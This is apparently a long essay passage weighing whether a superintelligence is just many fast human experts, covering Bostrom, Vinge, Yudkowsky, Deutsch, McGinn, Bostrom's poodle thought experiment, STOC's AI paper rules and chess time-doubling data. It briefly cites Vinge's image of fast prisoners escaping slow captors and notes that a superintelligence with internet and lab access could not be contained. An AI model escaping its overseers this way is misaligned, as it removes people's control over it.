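Even if each copy were no more able than a human expert, a group of copies would have some advantages over a group of people. Genewein and colleagues list several that grow as computers improve.

Perfect copying saves most of the time needed for training. Suppose an expert needs six months to learn how a hospital system works, and the system needs a thousand such experts. People would spend 500 person-years learning. If the experts were software, a company could train one copy for six months and then duplicate it, memories included. The company could also keep a backup from before the copy began work on a problem. If the copy became attached to a bad idea, the company could start again from the backup, which would never have encountered that idea. A human team that wants a fresh opinion cannot reset its own members in this way.

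Copies can also directly share what they learn. When an AI model learns from an example, a training program makes small changes to the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a thousand identical copies work on different cases, the program can average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so each learns something from every case. To learn from a thousand colleagues' operations, a surgeon has to read about them or watch them. Genewein and colleagues note that learning from recordings of someone else's decisions has a weakness, because the recordings may not show what would have happened if that person had chosen differently. But sharing everything keeps the copies alike, which would tend to make their errors more correlated.

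A program can stop for any length of time and then continue exactly where it stopped, so a fast mind would not have to wait through the 30,000 years that a drug trial might seem to last. Its operators could pause it until the results arrived, and other copies could use its chips in the meantime. Human organisations have to keep paying specialists during quiet periods, or dismiss them and hope to find others later.

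The picture of human experts also leaves out how much a digital mind could consider at once. According to Bostrom, people can hold only about four or five chunks of information in working memory, which stores what they are currently thinking about. A plan with 12 parts that all affect one another has 66 pairs to consider, so a person has to write things down and deal with a few at a time. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to keep a program of millions of lines in mind while they work on it. Bostrom warns against comparing a computer's memory directly with a person's working memory, but thinks a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at once relationships that people have to work through step by step.

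Digital minds have some disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues point out that computing with continuous signals, as brains largely do, could in principle use less energy. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to work out what matters most. Minds that can send each other everything they know may never need to summarise it, and may not develop the same kind of abstract understanding. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

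## The argument that faster and more numerous experts understate the gap

Fifty million experts running at ten times human speed would do an enormous amount of thinking, but all of it would be the sort of thinking that human experts do. Some writers believe that a superintelligence would differ from people mainly in which thoughts it could have, so a description based on speed and numbers leaves out most of the gap. Their argument has four premises:

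1. Speed and copies increase how much thinking a mind gets done, but do not change which thoughts it can form.
2. Some tasks are beyond a given kind of mind at any realistic speed and in any realistic number.
3. Human minds are far from the best possible kind.
4. Machines could be of a better kind.

If all four are true, a team of fast experts gives at most a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. This conclusion is about what is possible, so a particular machine might still consist only of copied experts, in which case the description would fit it exactly.

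The argument also assumes that better minds could do some of the tasks that people cannot. No general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. Neither people nor computers can do this, so the task is not evidence of a gap between them.

### A dog's thousand years

Vinge thought speed mattered. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by captors who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out over a period of years. Three years for them would be about a minute and a half for the captors. But Vinge also thought that many speculations about superintelligence wrongly assumed a mind that was only faster, and that strong superhumanity was a better guide to the future.

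His comparison with a dog explains why. At 10,000 times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through a thousand years in about five weeks. It might learn a great deal about smells and its owners' habits, but nobody expects it to arrive at the idea of a prime number. Bostrom agreed in 1998 that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. He was more cautious about human brains, reporting only that "some people think" a superintelligence could exist that none would match at any speed.

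*Superintelligence 5* compares the options to those of a baker, who can bake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. A thousand fast bakers with the same poor recipe will produce a lot of poor cakes.

Real bakers, however, improve their recipes with practice. A student who cannot follow a proof in October may follow it easily in May, so extra time does open up new thoughts. Supporters of the premise therefore have to say that each kind of mind has a limit to what it can learn, however long it has. Vinge believed this, and wrote that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would live through three thousand years in less than four months.

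Dogs clearly have such a limit. It is less clear that people have one that matters, because they can write down what they learn and build on it. Some philosophers also argue that any reasoning mind could eventually work out whatever another could.

Vinge's account of evolution also shows why a better kind of mind may look to an observer like a merely faster one. He pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. People gained this speed from a new ability to imagine the results of their actions, not from faster neurons.

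### Quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "quality superintelligence" for a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, but it would not have to be better or faster at the tasks people can do. Bostrom explained the idea by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with those who lack it.

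The comparison between people may be more useful, because they are alike in almost every other way. People with face blindness can have good eyesight and high intelligence but fail to recognise a friend's face. Looking for ten times as long would probably not help much, and neither would asking ten other people with the same condition. There may be equally useful abilities that every human lacks, and nobody would notice, just as people would have no name for face blindness if everyone had it.

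A machine might have some of these abilities. People have specialised brain circuits for vision, but must use slow general reasoning for many other tasks. Most people can see at a glance that a cup is behind a jug, but have to work through a page of algebra line by line. A mind with a system for algebra as good as human vision might see the answer at a glance.

People with face blindness often recognise others by voice, hair or walk, which suggests that a mind can sometimes reach the same result another way. Bostrom distinguished between direct reach, the tasks a form of superintelligence is suited to, and indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first creating another form. He thought that speed, collective and quality superintelligence had the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. A team of fast experts might design a quality superintelligence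 and give it the problem.

The lower bound therefore applies to what the team can think of for itself, not to everything it might eventually bring about. If a machine's work counted as the achievement of the team that built it, the gap would close, but so would the gap between humanity and any superintelligence that people built. Genewein and colleagues limited their human group to the technology of 2010 for much the same reason.

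### Chimpanzees and one-time gains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ranked the ways of using extra computing power for minds as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who had forecast an economy of copied human brains. Yudkowsky ranked extra copies lowest because they do little for serial work, and because a fast processor can imitate several slow ones but several slow ones can't always imitate a fast one. He guessed that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the normal size would probably be no improvement, despite having twice the total brain size.

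He ranked better design above size and speed, arguing that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output and that the species that dominates the planet does not have the fastest neurons. He concluded that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences. Hanson replied that he did not think the effects of brain size and design were negligible, but had left them out of his model because every model leaves out something important.

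The chimpanzee comparison has a serious weakness. People went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but people are also far more numerous and can talk to one another. The more that numbers and language explain the human lead, the less of it is due to better individual brains. Perhaps people pulled ahead mostly because they could accumulate knowledge across generations. A species might make that gain only once, in which case an even better brain would not bring another like it.

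Yudkowsky responds to this objection that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra, so knowledge can build up only among minds able to grasp it. He adds that people may have barely begun to share what they know, whereas AI copies could exchange complete skills, like thousands of telepathic Einsteins. He also considers the reply that the first small amount of sharing might matter more than all the rest.

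A simple model illustrates that answer. Suppose each mind makes one discovery of its own and learns a fixed share of everyone else's:

| Number of minds | Share of others' discoveries learned | Discoveries known to each mind |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | None | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1% | About 1,000,000 |

A thousand minds that communicate a little outperform a hundred million that don't communicate at all, but even perfect communication doesn't let a thousand minds outperform a hundred million that share 1%. For a fixed large number of minds, going from 1% to complete sharing still brings a hundredfold gain.

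Yudkowsky also points to the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. This is hard to explain if most of the benefit comes from the first improvement in communication. But the example may count against the claim that a team of experts understates the gap, because digital experts would also communicate better. If language and sharing explain most of the human lead over chimpanzees, and better sharing would bring more large gains, then a big, fast, closely connected team is a good description of what a superintelligence would add.

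Evolution offers some evidence that individual brains mattered too. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. As the brain's design improved, a smaller brain that used less energy could have provided the same ability. Brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking continued to help our ancestors survive and have children. This does not show that extra thinking would have helped them without language, since one use of a bigger brain may have been to talk.

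Another version of the objection is that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. People can understand the number thirty-seven, which chimpanzees apparently cannot. Minds work this way in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, so fast computers run many human-level minds but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky finds this version much weaker than the one about communication. Some people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and some could probably never learn it, so reaching the human level does not give a mind a usable grasp of every idea.

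Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology anyone can now imagine seems understandable to people. This is weak evidence, because people would not have imagined technologies they cannot understand. He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all of them. His doubt is reasonable, but we cannot tell from the history of a single species how many thresholds there are.

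### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, argues that people are not close to the best possible kind of mind. If they were, these missing thresholds would hardly matter. He draws intelligence as a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left-hand end, with a long stretch to their right. In everyday life the line seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein, because people deal socially only with other people. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

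Yudkowsky puts the two people so close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Mice have these parts too, so the list does not show that a chimpanzee is much further from Einstein than an ordinary person is. Brains of similar design can also achieve very different things. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person of his time, but Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann does not seem to have needed a brain even twice as large. So even if Yudkowsky is right about how close the two brains are in design, Hofstadter could be right about the distance in achievement.

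The point about von Neumann also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because if small differences between brains can matter so much, larger ones might matter much more, though how much more is unknown. Differences between people show how much ability varies within one design, but they are weak evidence of what other designs could do. In chess, it was possible to play far better than the best human, but other fields may leave little room for improvement.

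In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky also says he thinks brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who deserved more of the meat. He compares Einstein's use of such a brain for physics to building the fastest car ever made entirely of Jello. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper takes a person's full concentration, even though the brain is using trillions of connections between neurons.

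Yudkowsky also calculates how many insights a person would have time for. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 192 a day, or 5,760 in a 30-day month. Nobody comes close to that. But those five minutes often follow months of preparation, so the calculation probably exaggerates how much time is wasted. Yudkowsky admits that he took the right-hand end of his line, with its planet-sized brains, from science fiction, and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. The poor fit between brains and physics is better evidence that minds could improve.

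### The physical limits on brains

Human brains have biological limits that a machine would not have. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, points out that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Evolution also cannot plan ahead, and humans are just the first generally intelligent design that worked.

Signals in the brain are also slow and, according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, each operation gives off about a million times as much heat as the theoretical minimum at room temperature.

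Most of these facts are about speed and energy, so they support the idea of faster or more numerous minds, which the accelerated-experts picture already includes. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* similarly lists fast thinking, copying and freedom from sleep before any improvement in the quality of an AI's thought. Showing that the picture leaves something out requires finding limits on what a single brain can do with its time.

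One such limit may be the length of a reliable chain of reasoning. Neurons fire slowly enough that a brain can perform only about a hundred steps that depend on one another in a second. A computer can perform billions of such steps without a mistake. A sped-up person would perform more steps each second but would still make mistakes and lose track of where they were.

The evidence on brain size is weaker than the warehouse comparison suggests. Among people, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with general mental ability, so it could account for about 9% of the variation, and some of that may come from childhood nutrition. Yudkowsky notes that some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between chimpanzees and people lies mostly in how their brains process information.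 If quadrupling the size of an ape-like ancestor's brain had been enough to produce people, evolution would probably have done so much sooner.

Better ways of processing information may take much more computing. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* considered how much it would take to hold more items in working memory. If a mind has to compare every item with every other, going from five items to nine takes about three times as much computing. If it has to try every possible order, it takes about 3,000 times as much, because five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880. Nobody knows which calculation is closer to the way people think, so a better working memory might take little extra computing or might use up most of a machine's hardware advantage.

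Whether anyone could build a better kind of mind is a separate question. AISafety.info argues that AI developers can search a much wider range of designs than evolution could. People can also edit AI systems, and the systems might one day edit themselves, although the internal workings of today's systems are hard to understand.

Yudkowsky adds that evolution improved our ancestors' brains through random changes, with no foresight, and that the fossil record shows no sign of each improvement taking much longer than the last. He expects designers who can think ahead to do better. But he says that improvements that are easy for evolution may be hard for human engineers, and vice versa. Better kinds of mind seem very likely to be physically possible, but it is much harder to say when anyone will find one.

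Even writers who believe in better kinds of mind often describe them as teams. AISafety.info says that AIs could become "qualitatively smarter", but then compares an advanced system to a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in *That Alien Message* and explained why in *My Childhood Role Model*. If he had described a superintelligence looking through a webcam, he wrote, readers would have wondered how it could know what a picture was. Because the story had thousands of Einsteins in it, readers put themselves in the characters' place and used their own ingenuity. The comparison is easy to reason about because the team's members are people, but it may fall short for the same reason.

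### An argument from animals

Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" in describing what would follow the arrival of superhuman minds, and he chose the rise of humankind. The case against describing a superintelligence as a group of people thus depends heavily on comparing people to animals facing something better. If comparisons with experts are untrustworthy because no superintelligence has ever existed, the same doubt applies to comparisons with dogs.

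Dogs also differ from people in ways that matter here. A person who fails to solve a problem can often say what is missing, ask for help or invent a notation that makes the problem easier. A dog can do little of this and does not know that mathematics exists.

The animal comparison is still a good counterexample to the claim that speed and numbers can always make up for a lack of ability, because they cannot do so for dogs. It is much weaker as a forecast. Applying it to superintelligence requires assuming that some possible machine would surpass people as people surpass dogs, and neither Vinge nor Bostrom had direct evidence for that. The comparison with face blindness avoids the differences between species, but it concerns only one ability, and people who lack it can do almost everything else.

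The second premise, that some tasks are beyond a given kind of mind, is therefore well supported for animals but only plausible for humans. Supporters can fairly ask why humans should be free of such limits just because they are the first species able to discuss them. But supporters bear the burden of showing that there are important thoughts no human team could reach.

### The dispute over Amodei's geniuses

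In 2026, people who write about AI risk argued online about whether Amodei believed in superintelligence. The critic who started the argument thought he probably did not. To the critic, this belief meant thinking that superhuman intelligence would bring much greater power to shape the world and that building it was practical. The critic thought the achievements Amodei expected from a country of geniuses fell short of what a real superintelligence would produce, and that a vastly smarter mind could develop advanced nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) in much less than a couple of decades.

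Others replied that a country of geniuses was obviously a superintelligence. It fits Bostrom's definition, because it would greatly outperform the best human minds across many fields. They thought Amodei simply expected superintelligence to have less effect than the critic did, and pointed out that none of the usual definitions requires it to transform the world quickly. The critic conceded that their definition did not rule out Amodei's geniuses, but maintained that they meant something else by "superintelligence".

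The replies were right about the word, but the critic's complaint was reasonable whatever the country is called. Someone who plans for many very able people may not be planning for a machine with ideas that no such people would have.

In a note to his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that this would have a smaller effect than readers might imagine. In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at some of the problems he cared about. He again cited the need for experiments and legal approval.

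One participant in the online argument suggested separating how intelligent a machine could become from how strongly the world would resist change, which seems the right way to understand the disagreement. Amodei could accept all four premises of the understatement argument and still expect a better mind to cure diseases only a little sooner than his geniuses would.

### Predicting results without predicting thoughts

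A more awkward problem for the argument is that nobody can give an example of a thought that people cannot have. Vinge met this problem as a novelist. One of his first published stories, "Bookworm, Run!", was about a chimpanzee whose intelligence had been raised with the help of a computer, but he never wrote the sequel about the first human to be enhanced in the same way. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", as Vinge recalls in a passage from *Vingean uncertainty*. *My Childhood Role Model* makes a similar point about philosophy, that a person imagining what a superintelligence would say is limited to what their own mind can produce.

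But people can know something about a mind without knowing its thoughts. *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. If its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, they could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. They could not predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would beat most people.

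To show that these are different kinds of knowledge, the article describes a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move from either player, but very different expectations about who will win.

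Suppose the spectator gives a total probability of 10% on every turn to moves that look like blunders. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue will play about four such moves, and most will be real blunders. If Deep Blue plays a move that looks like a blunder, the spectator should suspect that it has seen something they missed. The spectator's probabilities for single moves don't capture this difference, because no person can work out where every possible move would lead.

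If a machine repeatedly solved problems that large teams of experts had failed to solve, its results would be evidence that faster and more numerous experts understate the gap, even if nobody could have predicted how it would solve them. The results would not prove this, because a fast team with enough time might have found the same solutions.

People can sometimes make this kind of prediction without knowing what a mind wants. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, people who found a well-designed alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, even if they did not know what the electricity was for. They might reasonably conclude that the machine's builders were more intelligent than humans.

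Results become harder to predict when a mind has more ways of acting. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock the board over, because of the rules of chess and because the program has no arms. Nobody could list a superintelligence's possible moves with the same confidence if it had access to the internet, laboratories and people willing to work for it.

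## Whether enough time would let any reasoning mind match a better one

An argument from computer science challenges the claim that some kinds of mind could never do certain tasks, however fast they thought. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation. If a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, a person could carry it out too, and a fast enough person could do so as quickly as the machine.

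### A person as a computer

Logicians call a method mechanical if it has a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in a finite number of steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a person must also be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, without needing insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can carry out every such method. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program written on their tape, so a person who can follow a universal machine's rules can also run any program.

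Alan Turing did something like this in 1952, when he played a chess program against the computer scientist Alick Glennie by working out its moves by hand. He and David Champernowne had designed the program in 1948, but it was too complex for the computers of the time. Each move took Turing up to 30 minutes, and the program lost. When researchers rebuilt it 60 years later, they found that Turing had departed from its rules on the very first move, probably because another move looked obviously better to him.

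A superintelligence on a digital computer would run a program, so a person could in principle run the same program by hand. The objection does not depend on the more disputed claim that human brains also work by computation.

### Twenty poodles

Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, argued that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius. His recipe has these steps:

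1. Teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give each dog its input, and the dog answers by pushing with a paw. Bostrom expected the training to take a few months.
2. Copy the dogs' brains into a simulation on an enormous computer.
3. Show the simulated dogs a virtual tape by stimulating their optic nerves, and read their answers from their motor nerves.
4. Write the instructions on one side of the tape, so that the dogs need not remember them. The dogs run back and forth along it, carrying out one simple instruction at a time.
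5. Treat the answer that most of the dogs give as the answer of the whole group, and give a virtual electric shock to any dog that disagrees.
6. Have the dogs run a general program for intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

Bostrom used twenty dogs because each would eventually get bored and make mistakes, but not all at once. If each dog is wrong on 5% of steps, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than eleven of the twenty are right on a given step is about one in 90 million. Bostrom estimates that a brain performs 10^17 operations a second, so even at one step per operation, the dogs would make about a billion errors in simulating one second of a genius's thought. With fifty dogs, the chance of any error in those 10^17 steps falls to about 1%. The vote works only if the dogs differ, because twenty copies of one dog with the same input would all make the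 same mistakes.

The recipe shows that, given the right program, enough speed, memory and protection against errors would let even a dog's brain produce works of genius. This is compatible with Bostrom's 1998 remark that speed alone would not raise a dog's brain to the human level, because the dogs in the recipe only follow the program's instructions.

The dogs would not understand the genius's work. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the intelligence is in the program, whoever or whatever runs it. In a reply with the same title, Anders Sandberg (1997) agreed, adding that a copied dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent.

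The programmer Hal Finney (1997) raised a more serious problem in *Re: Genius dogs*. Bostrom had assumed that a program for genius already existed, in which case an ordinary computer could run it much better than dogs could. Finney thought the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create. He wondered what a person running a million times faster could do using only "his own native reasoning powers".

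Bostrom answered that such a person would be a superintelligence if someone had taught them a universal intelligence algorithm, a general recipe for producing intelligence. He thought one might fit on the back of an envelope and that a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. For example, someone who knew enough about the Earth four billion years ago might simulate evolution until it produced a genius. Bostrom suggested that nobody had found such an algorithm because it would be "extremely inefficient" and practically useless. Another member of the list, The Low Golden Willow (1997), thought people already had one, which was to try many things, keep whatever worked best and repeat.

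Inefficiency is a severe problem for a person whose only advantage is speed. In a later message from Bostrom, Finney points out that simulating evolution would mean simulating much of the living world as well as brains, which might take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing. Blind search is even less efficient. There are about 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number. A mind running a million times faster could search a million times as many programs in the same period, but that would only let it search programs 20 bits longer. Evolution and human researchers do much better than blind search, but the poodle example gives no reason to think that a fast person would find the program in any useful time.

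### What imitation costs

Suppose that a person needs *k* steps to imitate each step of a better mind, and takes *s* steps in the time the better mind takes one. Then:

person's time / better mind's time = *k* / *s*

Suppose a person needs *k* times as much work as a better mind to solve a problem, but works *s* times as fast. The person keeps pace only if *s* is at least *k*. If *k* is 100 and *s* is 10,000, the person finishes in a hundredth of the time. If *k* is a million and *s* is still 10,000, the person needs a hundred days for each day of the better mind's work.

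*k* may be small if the person knows the better mind's method. Suppose a plan has 12 parts, any two of which might conflict, and the better mind can hold all 12 in working memory and spot the conflicts in one second. A person who can hold only four parts at a time can check six pairs at once, so they need at least 12 groups of four to cover all 66 pairs. At ten seconds a group, checking the plan takes two minutes. If one step is one second, *k* is 120, so a person running at 10,000 times normal speed would easily keep up.

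*k* is enormous if the person does not know the method and has to reproduce everything that happens inside the better mind. Suppose this mind has only as much computing power as a human brain, and the person does one operation every ten seconds with pencil and paper. The table shows how long the person would take to reproduce one second of the mind's thinking, based on Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power.

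| Speed of the person | Bostrom: 10^17 operations a second | Moravec: 10^14 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 billion years | 32 million years |
| 10,000 times | 3.2 million years | 3,200 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 32,000 years | 32 years |

More people would help, because many of a brain's operations happen in parallel. If Amodei's 50 million experts ran at ten times human speed and divided the arithmetic perfectly, they would take about 63 years to compute one second of thought on Bostrom's estimate, or 23 days on Moravec's. Computing the thought of a superintelligence larger than a human brain would take them longer.

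For most achievements, *k* is probably somewhere between these extremes, depending mainly on how much of the better mind's method people can understand. Universal computation guarantees that people can imitate any program, but not that they can do so in a reasonable time.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, believes that people can grasp any idea that any other being can. He calls people "universal explainers" and expects artificial general intelligence to have the same range of thought as humans.

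In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, David Deutsch argues that a brain can run any program if it has enough time and memory. He concludes that its hardware limits only its speed and memory, and that people could extend both with the same technology that any rival used. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he bases this universality on physics, arguing that a computer could in principle imitate any physical object in as much detail as anyone wanted.

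The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if an idea required a special part of the brain, that part would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do the same job. If someone lacked the part of the brain needed to feel love, for example, a device that sent the same signals would let them feel it. He guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks this would be highly immoral.

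The ape example shows a weakness in using Deutsch's argument to defend the accelerated-experts picture. An ape given a human mind would not be evidence of what apes can think. If people had to rewire their brains to follow a superintelligence, they too would end up with a different kind of mind. Deutsch may be right about what people could become, but the thought experiment is about experts as they are now, only faster and more numerous.

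Deutsch's claim that people already have the software they need is more relevant. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, they could learn to understand it, but that they might first have to absorb a culture of logic and mathematics and might not want to. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

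Patel thought differences in ability were a simpler explanation, and noted that identical twins raised apart tend to have similar IQs. Deutsch replied that the cause could be something nobody had measured, such as a subtle difference in how adults treat some children. Such replies make Deutsch's claim hard to test, because he can explain any failure to understand as the result of culture or lack of interest.

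Even if brains are universal computers, people may not be universal explainers. A home computer from 1990 could run any program that fitted in its memory, but it explained nothing. A commenter on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* also objects that quantitative limits can become qualitative ones. A universal machine has infinite memory and can load any program, whereas people have finite memories and cannot wipe their brains to load a new one. Paper gives them more storage, but someone who can keep only a few lines in mind might follow every step of a long explanation without ever seeing why the whole explanation works.

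Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects, much as Yudkowsky does, that evolution did not shape human brains for physics. This is weak evidence of a limit, because physicists have learned much about black holes with those same brains. But Deutsch also goes too far when he compares belief in such limits to belief in gods and magic, since a limit on what a brain can understand would be a natural fact, like a limit on what an eye can see.

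### Truths that may be closed to human minds

Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the idea of an electron.

McGinn also describes a mind whose ideas can only be copies of things it has perceived. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, which it would need to explain the boiling. Running it a million times faster would give it more copies of what it perceived, but not that idea.

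He thinks humans are in this position about how brains produce consciousness. Looking inward reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He accepts that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He argues more generally that human minds must work by some principles or other, and that nothing guarantees these allow people to solve every problem they can recognise.

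Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that having a true theory is different from finding it intuitive. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, even though they struggle to imagine a particle in two places at once. A theory of consciousness might likewise be correct and useful but never feel intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that their argument does not prove every truth is accessible to human minds.

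People also do not have to rely on their brains alone. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as they can picture a cube, but mathematicians can work out its properties. For example, each added dimension doubles the number of corners, so a square has 4, a cube has 8 and a tesseract has 16. People can combine mathematics with writing, instruments, computers and colleagues in endlessly many ways. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who says a problem is permanently beyond people must show that no possible combination of these aids would help.

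Nobody could meet that challenge, because nobody can list every aid people might invent. Believers in universal understanding have not shown that a suitable combination of aids always exists either. What counts as an aid also matters, because if an AI system finds a theory that no person can follow, people have the theory only in the way the poodles have the genius's ideas.

Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to slow gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last, than to stop suddenly. Extra speed would help with such a slowdown. If a discovery would take human experts ten thousand years of thought, the same experts running 10,000 times faster could make it in a year. Extra speed would make no difference under McGinn's kind of closure, because the experts could never form the necessary concepts.

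### Finding, checking and understanding

Matching a better mind can mean finding the same results, checking them or understanding them. Someone factoring 8,633 by trial division has to try 24 prime numbers to find the answer, 89 × 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Someone who notices that 8,633 is 93² − 4², and so equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), understands why the number splits this way and can use the same trick on other numbers.

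The argument from universal computation works best for checking answers. A proof written out in full is a list of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Anyone who can follow the rules can check it without insight, and the time this takes depends on the proof's length, not on how hard it was to discover. People might be able to check a superintelligence's proof even if they could never have found it. Much of what they would want from a superintelligence, such as a good law or a safe plan, has no list of steps they could check this way.

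Computers can also check proofs. *AI #170* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in a computer-checkable language called Lean, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A mathematician who trusts the checking program and has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem can accept such a result without following the proof.

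People can now also produce results they do not understand. The committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. It fears that authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

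The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules. No author may submit more than five papers, which should leave reviewers time for proper discussion. Authors must give their names, so that they stand behind their work. All submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI too, but under STOC's call for papers, every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper.

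Each paper also needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and why the results are interesting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare slides with AI but not to have AI give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, however good its technical content.

The committee's concern is not evidence that AI-written proofs are beyond human understanding, because an author who obtained a proof from a model last week may not have studied it. A correct proof that leading specialists had studied for years and still could not explain would be much better evidence.

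The mathematician Daniel Litt has suggested that when AI is better at every area of mathematics, mathematicians could still serve as a "locus of understanding". Mowshowitz expects AI to become better at that too, relatively soon.

Even if people can understand every idea, as Deutsch believes, they may not be able to discover every idea. Many physics students learn general relativity, but few could have discovered it. Finney argued that an average person would never come up with it, however long they thought. He proposed giving such a person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the tests used by Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. That person would have plenty of time but, unlike the poodles, no program to follow.

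## Evidence from games, teams and AI models on replacing ability with time and numbers

Finney proposed giving an average person unlimited time on hard puzzles. Nobody has done this, but testers often do something similar with chess programs. They play a program against a copy of itself that has twice as long to think, and convert the result into Elo points. Repeating the match at longer and longer times shows how much extra thinking time makes up for a given gap in playing strength. Evidence about human teams and AI models is less precise, but it covers work that is more like research.

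### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

In 2016 the chess tester Andreas Strangmüller ran a large experiment of this kind, whose results appear in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics*. He had copies of Komodo 9.3, a leading program of the time, play each other in matches of 3,000 games. In the first match, one copy had 10 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the other had twice as much. He doubled both copies' time for each new match, until the copy with more time had about 43 minutes plus 26 seconds per move.

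| Doubling | Elo points gained | Won by the copy with more time | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 2nd | 133 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| 3rd | 112 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
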